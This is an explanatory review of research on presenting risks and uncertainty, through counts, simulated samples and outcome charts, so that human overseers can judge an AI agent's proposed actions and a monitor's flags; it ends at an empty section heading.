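In *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024) rebuilt the four tools with advice from Kaufmann and tested them in four online studies with 3,804 people. Participants divided £100 between a safe deposit and a stock, then adjusted the split over 20 rounds, each standing for a quarter of a year. The deposit always paid 0.83% a quarter.

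In the first study, the stock returned 2.16% on average. In the second, it had the same returns except for a 2% chance each quarter of a crash that wiped out about 70% of the money invested. This reduced its average return to 0.98 × 2.16% − 0.02 × 70% = 0.72%, slightly less than the deposit paid. A tool that helped people understand the stock should have made them invest less in it, while one that only encouraged risk should have made them invest more.

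The table gives the average share of money that people put into the stock after using each tool. Those in the last column had invested for 20 rounds before they saw the tool.

| Tool | No crash | Rare crash | Rare crash, after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 51% | 47% | 40% |
| Sampled returns, one number at a time | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Chart of the distribution | 55% | 53% | 49% |
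| Risk tool | 53% | 56% | 48% |

Lejarraga and colleagues found no systematic effect of any tool on investments or on people's understanding, compared with the other tools or with a control group that used none. Two further studies repeated the version without a crash and also found no difference between the risk tool and the description. One improved the instructions, and the other paid larger bonuses and removed a slider that started at an even split.

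One partial exception was that when a crash was possible, the description led to the most cautious investing, which was the right choice. The description stated that £100 would grow to an expected £115.43 in the stock and £117.91 in the deposit, so readers could see which was better on average. People who sampled had to estimate this, and anyone who drew 20 returns from the stock had a 67% chance of seeing no crash. The difference in caution may therefore have had little to do with how people weigh rare events.

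### Why the studies might disagree

Inattention probably doesn't explain the null results. The researchers excluded people who failed two of six attention checks, and the tools had no more effect among the most attentive, engaged or financially knowledgeable participants. Participants also responded to their results, as those with at least half their money in the stock were 2.4 times as likely to reduce that share after a crash as to increase it. Payment and the mix of participants were fairly similar to those in the 2013 experiments.

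A more plausible explanation is that the earlier participants made a single investment decision after using the tool, as did the students in the study by Bradbury and colleagues. The later participants knew they would make 20 decisions and see the result of each, so they could give the tool less attention and learn about the stock from the game. But even their first decisions, which are closest to the original experiments, did not differ by tool.

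Returns also looked smaller when stated quarterly. The 2013 experiments used annual returns of 3.35% and 8.95%, and Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that the quarterly figures, 0.83% and 2.16%, may have made taking risks less tempting.

The time period may have affected understanding too. After the game, participants estimated how often £100 in the stock would be worth less than £100 after five years. If quarterly returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the answer is about 13% without the crash and 41% with it. Yet average answers were 38% to 40% in the first study and 37% to 41% in the second, close to the chance of losing money in a single quarter, which is about 39% without the crash and 40% with it. People may have learned the quarterly risk and failed to convert it into a five-year risk. The match could also be a coincidence, since averages of widely scattered guesses often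 fall near the middle.

A simulation should cover the whole period that a decision affects. Suppose an agent asks for standing permission to run a migration every week, and each run independently has a 4% chance of destroying records. Over 50 weeks, the chance of at least one loss is 87%. Sampling whole 50-week periods would show the overseer this risk directly, whereas sampling single runs would leave them to work it out.

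The original effect may also have been smaller than it seemed, or specific to its setting. The replication was preregistered, with a planned 173 people per group, while two of the main 2013 experiments averaged 69, so it is the stronger evidence on investment tools. It does not bear on Hogarth and Soyer's results on probability problems. Lejarraga and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which simulated experience helped patients with chronic pain judge the risks of strong opioids.

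### Who draws the outcomes, and how

Simulations differ in whether people draw the outcomes themselves and in whether the same card can be drawn twice. For example, 25 cards could represent the migration, with one marked "records destroyed" and 24 marked "1 hour saved". Someone who draws without replacement sets each card aside and sees the failure exactly once in 25 draws. Someone who draws with replacement returns each card before drawing again, so in 25 draws they have a 36% chance of never seeing the failure and a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice.

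*Control over Sampling and Generation Process*, an online experiment with 422 people, tested both features. Participants chose between two options, each with two independent outcomes. They saw the probabilities in a still display, watched outcomes appear one by one, or drew the outcomes themselves. The draws were with replacement for some participants and without replacement for others.

People most often chose the option with the higher expected value when they watched a sequence drawn without replacement. Having participants draw the outcomes brought no further benefit and may have added mental effort. This is evidence against Hogarth and Soyer's advice that decision makers should use simulations actively, at least for simple choices. It suggests that an agent can show an overseer a fixed sequence without losing much. But no format worked very well, because only about half of the participants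 followed expected value.

People estimated probabilities more accurately from static displays than from sequences and rated the static displays as more informative, but these displays did not lead to the best choices. Testing only whether overseers can repeat the risk could therefore lead to choosing the wrong format.

Drawing without replacement also requires an agent to know the proportions before it makes the cards. A deck with one failure in 25 cards is another way of stating a 4% probability. If an agent has only run the migration 25 times on test copies, those runs are draws with replacement, and presenting them as a complete deck would hide the uncertainty about the true failure rate.

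### One at a time or all at once

Bohren, Hascher and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognitive Foundation for Perceiving Uncertainty*, found that showing people the same outcomes one at a time instead of all at once can reverse their choices. They offered 785 investors two assets with the same possible payoffs, from $0 to $2 in steps of 20 cents. One version had 11 equally likely situations. The first asset paid 20 cents more than the second in ten of them, but in the eleventh it paid nothing while the second paid $2. Both paid $1 on average.

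Some participants saw every situation together in a chart, which stayed on the screen while they chose. Others saw each situation once, in random order, with no summary at the end. Both groups saw every situation, so small samples could not cause a difference between them. Participants chose the asset that usually did better 42% of the time when they saw everything together, but 85% of the time when they saw one situation at a time. Their estimates of the payoffs shifted in the same direction.

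Bohren and colleagues attribute the two errors to attention and memory. In a chart, the rare $2 difference stands out and gets too much weight. Their model ranks situations by how much they stand out and weights equally likely ones in proportion to δ^k, where k is the rank and δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the ten ordinary situations tie for second place, the rare one gets a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.25) = 1/6 instead of 1/11. The second asset then seems worth 17 cents more than the first, although their averages are equal.

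When people see outcomes in a sequence, they have to remember them. The model assumes that someone who misremembers a payoff confuses it with a similar one. If they recall the second asset's rare $2 payoff as $1, halfway to the first asset's payoff, the second asset loses half of its one big advantage. The same error in an ordinary situation changes the comparison by only 10 cents.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing each display. Making the rare situation less prominent in the chart raised the share choosing the first asset from 42% to 66%. Among people who saw one situation at a time, keeping a record of the payoffs lowered that share by more than 20 percentage points. Together, the changes eliminated the gap between the displays.

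If overseers react similarly, showing 25 migrations at once on a page could lead them to overweight the one that destroys a database, while showing 25 accounts in turn could lead them to underweight it. Keeping earlier outcomes visible as new ones appear might reduce both errors. The risk tool already does this by adding each draw to a chart, though it did not make people more cautious about the crash in the 2024 study.

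The order of warnings and samples may also matter. Lejarraga and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Barron, Leider and Stack in which people were more likely to ignore a warning after a series of safe outcomes than when they had no previous experience. An agent that gives both a warning and samples might do better to put the warning first.

### What else an outcome can show

*Communicating Risks More Comprehensively Using Simulated Experience* argues that risk communication focuses on probabilities and neglects other aspects of a risk, some of which simulated experience can convey. For the migration, these could include what kind of failure occurs, when it happens and how severe it is.

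Failures can vary in severity, so the 49 hours needed to restore the records could be an average. For example, three-quarters of failures might take 10 hours to repair and the rest 166. The average would still be 49 hours and the chance of failure 4%, but the overseer would face a 1% chance of losing more than four working weeks. Someone with a deadline next month might care more about that chance than about the average.

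The seriousness of a failure can depend on when someone notices it. If the migration deletes a table, the overseer may notice within minutes and restore a backup. If it swaps two customers' addresses, the error may go unnoticed for weeks, until new backups have replaced the good ones. A sampled outcome can show the type of damage, when someone notices it and what the repair costs together. An agent could state probabilities instead, but it would need many of them to show which kinds of damage go with which delays and costs.

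Vivid outcomes can also influence behaviour directly. In *After the virtual flood*, people who experienced a flood in virtual reality invested significantly more in protection in a later game than a control group did. Their investments seemed to fall after four weeks, but the drop was not statistically significant. More protection is useful if people had underestimated the danger, but the increase doesn't show that they chose the right amount.

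## Stating risks as counts instead of percentages

An agent could write "of 100 migrations like this one, 4 destroy records" instead of "4% chance of destroying records". This takes one line and needs no simulation, but still describes the risk as a number of cases. Psychologists have found that counts can greatly improve people's reasoning about risk, but their best-known evidence comes from problems in which people have to combine several probabilities. Counts help there if they preserve the base rate, which is how common an event is in the whole group. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. An overseer who reads "4 in 100" instead of "4%" has no probabilities to combine, so that evidence gives little reason to expect the change to improve decisions.

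### A flagged action, worked both ways

Suppose a monitor checks an agent's actions and flags the ones that look harmful. One percent of the actions are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and about 5% of the harmless ones. How likely is a flagged action to be harmful?

Bayes' rule gives the answer by dividing the probability that an action is both harmful and flagged by the total probability of a flag:

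P(harmful | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.0505) = 0.009 / 0.059 ≈ 15%

Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts: 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of those 10 and 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Of its 59 flags, 9 are correct, or about 15%. The overseer only has to add and divide, because whoever wrote the counts has already done the multiplication.

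Not all counts have this advantage. The monitor's developer could also write that 1 in 100 actions is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90 in 100 harmful actions and 5 in 100 harmless ones. These counts are correct, but using 100 for both groups makes harmful actions look as common as harmless ones. An overseer who compared the 90 with the 5 would conclude that 95% of flags are correct. Getting to 15% from these counts takes the same multiplication as before.

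The mistake would not change the decision about a migration with a 2% decision threshold, since the overseer should refuse at both 15% and 95%. But suppose another action saves 1 hour if it works and loses 3 hours if it does harm, so the threshold is 25%. Approving such an action when it is flagged saves about 0.4 hours on average, but an overseer who thinks the risk is 95% would refuse it.

Software can do this calculation, so a monitor could report only "15%". The counts still help explain why most flags are false alarms even though the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. They also make the answer easier to update. If the agent moves to a riskier job in which 100 of 1,000 actions are harmful, the same monitor will flag 90 of those and about 45 of the other 900, so two-thirds of its flags will be correct.

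### How much natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested problems of this kind on 60 students who did not know Bayes' rule. In one problem, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who do not. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but 95 of 100 physicians in an earlier study estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%.

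The students worked through 15 such problems, each in two versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method.

| Information given | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| How common the condition is, and how often the test is positive with and without it | 16% | 46% |
| How often the test is positive, and how often a person both has the condition and tests positive | 28% | 50% |

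Many wrong answers came from recurring mistakes. For the flagged action, the three most common mistakes would give 0.9% (the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged), 90% (the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags) and 85% (that 90% minus the 5% of harmless actions that the monitor flags).

In a second study, 15 other students solved problems stated either as probabilities for one person ("the probability is 1% for a woman") or as percentages of a group ("1% of women"). They reasoned correctly 12% of the time with the first wording and 11% with the second, so referring to a group was not enough to help them. This is the closest test in the paper to rewriting a single percentage, although the group wording still used percentages rather than counts such as "1 in 100".

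McDowell and Jacobs tried to reconcile 20 years of research on natural frequencies in a meta-analysis, described in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016) and published in full in 2017. On average, 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems stated with probabilities, and 24% solved those stated with natural frequencies. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson add in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) that with a visual aid, the rates were 26% for probabilities and 47% for natural frequencies.

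Professionals show similar gains. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers answered 20% of problems correctly with percentages and 39% with natural frequencies. Medical students improved from 7% to 45% in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Watching the cases appear one by one may help even more. In an experiment by Schulze and Hertwig (2022), adults solved 79% of problems after seeing every case dealt out as a card, compared with 18% after reading probabilities.

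### Why many people still fail

Natural frequencies help, but three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis still got the answer wrong. To find out why, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined the written work of 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student worked on one problem stated in probabilities and one in natural frequencies.

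When the problem gave counts, 49% of the students turned them back into probabilities before calculating. Only 18% converted in the other direction.

| Format given | Format the student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

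Weber and colleagues attribute the conversions to the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar method even when a simpler one would work. German schools mostly teach students to calculate with probabilities, and some students may think counts are not proper mathematics.

The students chose their own methods, so those who used counts might have understood the problems better to begin with. This is less likely because students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools, who have more mathematical training, used counts about as often as the other students, even though they solved 50% of the problems and the others solved 21%. The benefit of counts varied between problems. Giving counts instead of probabilities raised the success rate from 22% to 51% in a problem about heroin addiction, but only from 19% to 22% in one about car accidents.

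Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite experiments by Cosmides and Tooby in which the benefit of counts fell by about half when the information and the question were in different formats. An overseer may face this mismatch routinely, because a monitor's record covers many actions but the overseer has to decide about one. A report could reduce the mismatch by having the overseer first work out how many of the 59 flagged actions are harmful, or by stating that number.

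Counts still leave some arithmetic, and even that deters some people. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes research by Ayal and Beyth-Marom in which performance dropped sharply when a problem needed more than one numerical operation, even though each was simple. Writing "9 of the 59 flagged actions are harmful" spares the overseer from adding 9 harmful actions to 50 harmless ones.

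Clearer wording can also help without changing the format. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which rewording the same problem raised accuracy from about 5% to over 40%. They also report that people who are good with numbers do better in both formats, and that many people who are not good with numbers still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

Training is another option for people who oversee agents regularly. In a study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that the review describes, people who learned to draw natural frequencies as grids or trees solved 75–90% of problems after training and were still highly accurate five weeks later. People who learned to put probabilities into Bayes' rule reached about 60%, then fell to about 20%. But when the researchers offered rewards, the Bayes' rule group stayed at around 70%, partly because some people practised. Formulas can work for overseers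 who have a reason to keep using them.

### Evolved counting or visible groups

Psychologists disagree about why natural frequencies help. In the ecological rationality account, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to learn from events observed one at a time, long before anyone invented percentages. They compare testing people with probabilities to entering binary numbers into a pocket calculator, which would give wrong answers even though it can multiply.

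Supporters of the rival nested sets account argue that counts help by showing which groups lie inside which. For example, the 9 harmful flagged actions are part of the 59 flagged actions, which are part of the 1,000. If they are right, anything that makes these groups clear should help, including percentages. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer add in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* that people should process natural frequencies easily and automatically on the evolutionary account, but have to analyse how the groups relate on the nested sets account.

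Some of the evidence that Fenwick and colleagues review supports the nested-sets explanation. Even with natural frequencies, people do better if they have better working memory or are more inclined to check their first intuition, which suggests that the format does not make the answer automatic. In a training study, students learned equally well from diagrams worded as chances and diagrams worded as frequencies. When advanced medical students had diagrams showing all the relevant groups, they solved 70–73% of problems with probabilities, not far below the 80% they solved with natural frequencies. However, those students already knew the subject, and the diagrams left them little to calculate.

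The 1995 experiment is harder to explain by visible groups alone. The probability version in the second row of the first table gives the two figures needed for the answer. For the monitor, these would be a 5.9% chance that an action is flagged and a 0.9% chance that it is both harmful and flagged. Students only had to divide the second figure by the first, but they got just 28% of these problems right, compared with 50% when they had counts. A supporter of the nested-sets explanation could reply that probabilities about one woman do not make it obvious that one group lies inside another.

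The two accounts also overlap. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have pointed out that their original theory already included the relations between groups and the simpler calculation. Experiments that compare natural frequencies with ordinary probabilities cannot easily distinguish the accounts, because both predict that people will do better with counts. Someone designing reports for overseers can use "9 of the 59 flagged actions are harmful" whichever account is right. The dispute matters more for displays that show groups without counts, such as a bar divided into percentages.

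Natural frequencies can also make some questions harder to answer. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* tested how well people judge the probability that two things are both true, such as an action being both harmful and flagged. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people did better with probabilities in three of the five formats tested. Those formats already stated the required probability, whereas people using frequencies had to find and combine two counts.

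### Denominators and comparable cases

People reading a count can pay too little attention to the second number, an error called denominator neglect. An overseer may find "40 of 1,000 migrations destroy records" more alarming than "4 of 100" because 40 is larger than 4. An overseer may also mistake "1 in 50" for a larger risk than "1 in 25" because 50 is larger than 25. Using the same denominator in every report makes the risks easier to compare. If the denominator is always 1,000, an overseer with a 2% threshold can remember to refuse anything above 20.

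Natural frequencies have several denominators, so people can also pick the wrong one. The 9 harmful actions that the monitor flags can be counted out of 10 harmful actions, 59 flagged actions or 1,000 actions overall. Fenwick and colleagues describe studies by Talboy and Schneider in which almost everyone who got such a problem wrong had used a number straight from the text, such as the size of the whole sample. People did better when the question repeated the correct group.

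Choosing the group can be difficult even for the agent. Suppose 15 of a company's last 1,000 migrations destroyed records. In 50 of the 1,000, the agent had not confirmed the database address, and 5 of those 50 destroyed records. If the agent has not confirmed the address this time, it could truthfully report a risk of 1.5%, based on all migrations, or 10%, based on the similar ones. An overseer with a 2% threshold should approve the migration if the agent reports 1.5% and refuse it if the agent reports 10%.

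This is the reference-class problem, which arises because every case belongs to many groups with different rates. The narrower group is better here because an unconfirmed address is an obvious danger. But narrowing further soon leaves too few cases to estimate a rate. If only two of the 50 migrations involved the same database and both worked, that is hardly evidence that the risk is zero.

Percentages also depend on a reference class, but "a 10% risk" can leave it out entirely. "Of 100 migrations like this one, 10 destroy records" at least includes a group, but not what its migrations have in common. A more useful report would be "I have not confirmed the address. Of 50 earlier migrations where the address was also unconfirmed, 5 destroyed records." The overseer can then judge whether the comparison is fair and see that it rests on only 50 cases.

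A count may also suggest evidence that does not exist. Weber and colleagues distinguish observed frequencies from expected long-run frequencies, and "4 of 100 migrations destroy records" could be either. If the agent has only converted a 4% estimate into a count, it can write "I estimate that about 4 in 100 would destroy records" to avoid implying that anyone ran 100 trials.

### Counts in advice from an AI

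Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared percentages with counts among people taking advice from an AI. The 50 participants, most of them young and highly educated, had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. For each of 15 skin images, they judged whether it showed cancer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. Three of the images showed cancer, and the AI classified 12 of the 15 correctly.

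One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw its original confidence score, and a third saw a score that the researchers had adjusted to improve calibration. The fourth group saw frequencies derived from the adjusted score. For example, where the third group saw a confidence of 72, the fourth read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and would be correct on 51 of those 72.

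When participants disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when it was more confident. In the other groups, switching was not significantly related to the AI's confidence. Seeing frequencies also seemed to limit false reassurance. Among participants who had made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer, their confidence rose by 13 points in the group shown no score but fell by 2.5 points in the group shown frequencies.

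However, the frequencies did not stop people from accepting bad advice. Participants who had disagreed with a wrong AI answer switched to it 57% of the time with frequencies, 61% with adjusted scores, 50% with original scores and 44% with no score. These differences were not significant, and each rate comes from only 18 to 24 decisions. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 53% before the advice to 67% after it, but the AI alone scored 80%.

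One reason may be that the AI was sometimes confidently wrong. In one case, it called a cancer benign with an original confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had initially identified the cancer correctly. People who follow an AI's confidence more closely will also make more errors like this one, whatever the format.

The finding about switching is tentative too. Cao and colleagues looked for a relation with confidence in each group separately, and finding one in only one group does not show that the groups differ. Each group also had only about a dozen people.

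The messages differed in content as well as format. "Confidence: 72" didn't explain what the 72 referred to, while the frequency version described how often the AI would be right. That explanation might have helped even with percentages. The frequency message also had a reference-class problem. If "similar samples" means images that give the AI the same confidence, a calibrated AI would call all 100 benign and be right about 72 of them. But participants read that the AI would call 72 benign, with no mention of the other 28. They did not report understanding the frequencies better than the scores.

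In a later preregistered experiment, *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) considered people's numeracy and familiarity with the format. People and AI together performed no better when people saw the AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its recommendations. Adding guidance about what people and the AI could each do well made people better at relying on themselves when they should, and somewhat improved joint performance.

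In exploratory analyses, the difficulty and type of case seemed to affect performance, while numeracy and familiarity did not. Numeracy matters a great deal in the Bayesian problems. A likely reason for the difference is that those problems require people to combine several probabilities, while people taking advice from an AI usually only have to decide whether to trust the AI or themselves. Being good with numbers may not help much with that decision. In the skin cancer study, participants who reported knowing more about statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, but Cao and colleagues did not show that these participants were better at telling when the AI was right.

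## Charts that show possible outcomes

An agent can show a count of outcomes in a chart instead of writing it out. This helps most when the uncertain outcome is a quantity, such as how long a migration will take. The overseer can then use the chart to find the chance of missing any deadline, rather than only the one a sentence mentions.

Two kinds of chart show individual outcomes. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one draw from a distribution. A quantile dotplot is a still chart in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, such as 1 in 20. Researchers have tested them mainly with sports games, weather forecasts and invented measurements, and rarely with AI predictions.

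### Two charts from one forecast

Suppose the migration takes the database offline. The agent's forecast for the length of the outage is a bell curve with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Customers need the database again after 70 minutes, so there is a 16% chance of an overrun.

To make a hypothetical outcome plot, the agent samples one finishing time from the forecast, say 57 minutes, and marks it with a line on a time axis. A fraction of a second later, it replaces that line with one for a newly sampled time, say 66 minutes, and it keeps repeating this. The overseer sees the line move and can count how often it lands beyond 70 minutes.

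To make a quantile dotplot with 20 dots, the agent divides the forecast into 20 slices of 5% probability each and takes the middle value of each slice. This gives 40, 46, 48, 51, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 59, 61, 62, 63, 65, 66, 68, 69, 72, 74 and 80 minutes. The agent puts a dot at each time and stacks dots that are close together, so the pile is tallest around 60 minutes. The last three dots, at 72, 74 and 80 minutes, lie beyond the deadline, which suggests a 15% chance of an overrun.

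Every overseer sees the same 20 dots, but the random draws in an animation vary from one viewing to the next. If many overseers each watched 20 frames, about 15% would see at most one overrun and 8% would see six or more. However, a longer animation can show rare outcomes that the dots leave out. A migration of more than 83 minutes has a 1% chance, so it appears about once in 100 frames, while the last of the 20 dots is at 80 minutes.

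Animation and dotplots can be combined. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, animated 20 quantiles in shuffled order, so anyone who watched the full 8-second loop saw the same outcomes a dotplot would show. Viewers still saw the outcomes one at a time rather than together, a difference that reversed people's choices in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues.

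Dots make it easy to plan by counting. An overseer who accepts a 10% chance of an overrun can count two dots from the right and announce an outage of 73 minutes, which leaves only those two dots beyond it. Bus passengers face a similar problem when they decide how early to get to the stop, and Kay and colleagues (2016) developed quantile dotplots partly for bus arrival times. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) reported that quantile dotplots and charts of cumulative probability both improved people's decisions about when to catch a bus.

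People may first need an explanation of the dots. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) describes two pilot studies in which participants ranked charts from concrete to vague. In the first, participants ranked a quantile dotplot as vaguer than a smooth curve, and their comments showed that they didn't know this type of chart. In the second, participants got an explanation of the dotplot and ranked it as more concrete than the curve.

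### Animated outcomes against error bars

An overseer might also want to compare two forecasts, such as the finishing times of two migration scripts. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested how well people make such comparisons. They recruited 288 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them charts of the amounts of chemicals in vials of sea water. One group saw an animation that showed a new vial every 0.4 seconds, and they could pause it or step through it. Another group saw error bars that covered 95% of the vials. The third saw violin plots, which are shapes that are wider at more common values.

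The table gives the average error in people's answers to some of the questions, in percentage points.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is A above a mark? (little variation) | 5% or 95% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| How often is A above a mark? (much variation) | 39% or 61% | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| How often is B larger than A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
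| How often is B larger than A? | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| How often is B larger than A? (A and B correlated) | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| How often is B the largest of three? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

The animation had a large advantage when people compared quantities. To work out from error bars how likely B is to be larger than A, a viewer has to combine two averages and two spreads. If the quantities are independent and follow bell curves, that probability is Φ((μ_B − μ_A)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation and Φ converts the result into a probability. If A averages 50, B averages 60 and both have a standard deviation of 10, this is Φ(10/14.1), or 76%. More than half of the people who saw error bars for this case guessed about 50 points too low. People who saw the animation could count the frames in which B was higher.

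In the correlated case, A and B rose and fell together. Each frame of the animation showed both amounts in the same vial, so it preserved this relationship, but the still charts left it out. Someone who read the still charts perfectly and assumed that A and B were independent would have answered 59%, 26 points too low. Similarly, if two migration scripts both slow down when the server is busy, separate charts of their finishing times would not show how reliably one finishes before the other.

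The animation had no consistent advantage for judging a single quantity. When values varied widely, people's estimates of the average were off by 9.6 units with the animation and 2.1 with error bars, which marked the average with a line. The comparison between two quantities also favoured the animation in that no chart showed the difference between B and A. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that charting this difference would have made the question much easier. An agent that knows what the overseer wants to compare could chart the difference or just state the probability.

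A short viewing limits the precision of an estimate, even if the viewer counts perfectly. The standard error of a probability estimated from n frames is then √(p(1 − p)/n). The median participant watched 89 frames per chart. For a probability of 59%, perfect counting over 89 frames would give an average error of about 4 points, but participants' actual average error was 11 points. Most of the error therefore came from how people watched or counted. Hullman and colleagues also found no significant link between the number of frames watched and accuracy.

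### Reading a chart and acting on it

All of those questions asked for estimates, but Kale and colleagues asked 622 Mechanical Turk workers for both estimates and decisions. The workers played a game in which they ran a sports team. Each chart showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to buy the player for $1 million of game money. The prize for winning was $3.17 million, and the team had a 50% chance of winning without the player.

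Buying the player was worthwhile if it raised the team's chance of winning by more than 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points, to over 82%. In these charts, this decision threshold corresponded to a 74% chance that the team would score more with the player than without.

People underestimated the player's effect with every chart. When the charts had no separate line for the average, the average person's error was 8.6 points with quantile dotplots, 12.4 with smooth curves, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with 95% intervals. But smooth curves without average lines led to some of the best decisions for both narrow and wide distributions. Dotplots matched them only for narrow distributions, and only with average lines added.

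The main reason seems to be that people looked at the gap between the two distributions and ignored their width. Of the 442 people who gave usable descriptions of their method, 62% mentioned the distance between the distributions but not their spread, and only 8% took the spread into account. Because all the charts had the same axis, the two averages at the 74% threshold were about 3 points apart when the distributions were narrow but 9.5 points apart when they were wide, so the same improvement looked three times as large. With wide distributions, the average person was as likely as not to buy the player when the chance of winning was about 72%, which was too low, while with narrow distributions the average person's threshold was almost exactly right.

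Adding lines to mark the averages drew more attention to the gap between them. The lines usually made decisions worse, by about 2 percentage points of winning probability, and barely affected estimates. The effect may have been small because many people were already judging by that gap. An agent that marks "most likely: 60 minutes" on a chart might therefore make an overseer slightly more likely to overlook the spread, but the chart's scale could matter more.

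Animations did not repeat their earlier success. People could have found the answer directly by counting the frames in which the team scored more with the player, but only 19 of the 121 who saw animations and described their method reported doing this. Participants also had to do two tasks at once, which may have encouraged shortcuts. The size of the errors isn't directly comparable with the 2015 results, because Kale and colleagues calculated their errors from a model of the average person, in which individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

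Many people who estimated poorly still made good decisions. This may be partly because an error changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the decision threshold. People might also use different shortcuts for estimating and deciding. In addition, participants earned bonuses for their decisions but not for their estimates.

In *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making: A Tale of Two Tails*, Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023) tried to separate judgments from decisions more directly. They define a judgment as an assessment, such as how likely rain is, and a decision as a choice between options that leads to action, concerns the future and gives the person a stake in the result. Participants saw five options, including doing nothing, with different costs, benefits and chances of success. One group answered "What is the best option?" and the other "What do you choose?" The options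 concerned either a sports team or aid for children in a war.

In the first experiment, with 300 people, the groups did about equally well. Many people had perfect scores, so the researchers made the problems harder for a second experiment with 301 people. There, the group making decisions did somewhat better, apparently because people asked for a judgment more often chose to do nothing. An earlier study by Dimara and colleagues had found the opposite in choices between houses.

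These results are weak evidence about charts and probabilities. Both groups picked from the same list and neither estimated a probability, so the experiments tested the effect of wording a question as a judgment or a decision. Kale and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that accurate estimates do not always lead to better decisions. Oral and colleagues also cite studies in which people would pay more to reduce a risk shown as rows of icons instead of numbers, although other studies found that icons improve understanding. Similarly, an overseer could read 4% correctly from both a sentence and a dotplot, yet refuse only after seeing the dotplot.

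A chart may also have little advantage over a well-written sentence. Stokes and colleagues compared how people made decisions using charts, text or speech that forecast the overnight low temperature. The text gave the most likely low, a range with a 50% chance of containing it and the full range of possible lows. Charts and text led to the most rational decisions, although people who read text were less confident. Participants trusted speech most, even though it sometimes led to risky decisions.

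### When a drawn path crosses the viewer's location

When a chart shows possible outcomes individually, one of them can look like a prediction for a particular place. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) studied this with hurricane forecasts in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty" that widens along the forecast because the storm's later path is harder to predict. The alternative is a chart that draws a set of possible paths.

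In the first experiment, 179 students saw either the cone or a set of paths and judged how large or strong the storm would be when it reached an oil rig. Neither display contained information about changes in size or strength. Yet 70% of those who saw the cone thought it showed the storm growing, compared with 39% of those who saw paths. But people who saw the paths mistakenly thought the storm would be weaker where the lines were further apart.

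A second experiment tested whether individual lines mislead people. Forty-three students viewed maps that each showed two oil rigs about 100 km apart, and judged which rig would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better answer, because more of the possible paths ran close to it. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a line crossed the nearer rig, and in 304 of 688 when a line crossed the farther one.

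A third experiment let 35 students answer that the damage would be equal. When those answers are left out, the students chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when a line crossed it, and in 1 of 481 when a line crossed the nearer one. Padilla and colleagues conclude that people gave too much weight to a single line. The lines were only a sample of possible paths, so the storm could easily pass between them.

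An overseer could make the same mistake with sampled outcomes of a migration. Suppose the agent believes there is a 3% chance of losing the invoices and a 1% chance of losing the customer orders. In a set of 20 outcomes, the only failure might be "customer orders erased". An overseer with time to back up one table would be tempted to choose the orders, although the invoices are more likely to be lost. Showing the agent's probability for each table alongside the outcomes would correct this. Replacing the set with new ones might also help, because the orders probably wouldn't be the failure every time. The hurricane experiments did not test this, because they used still maps rather than changing ones.

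### Charts of an AI's uncertainty

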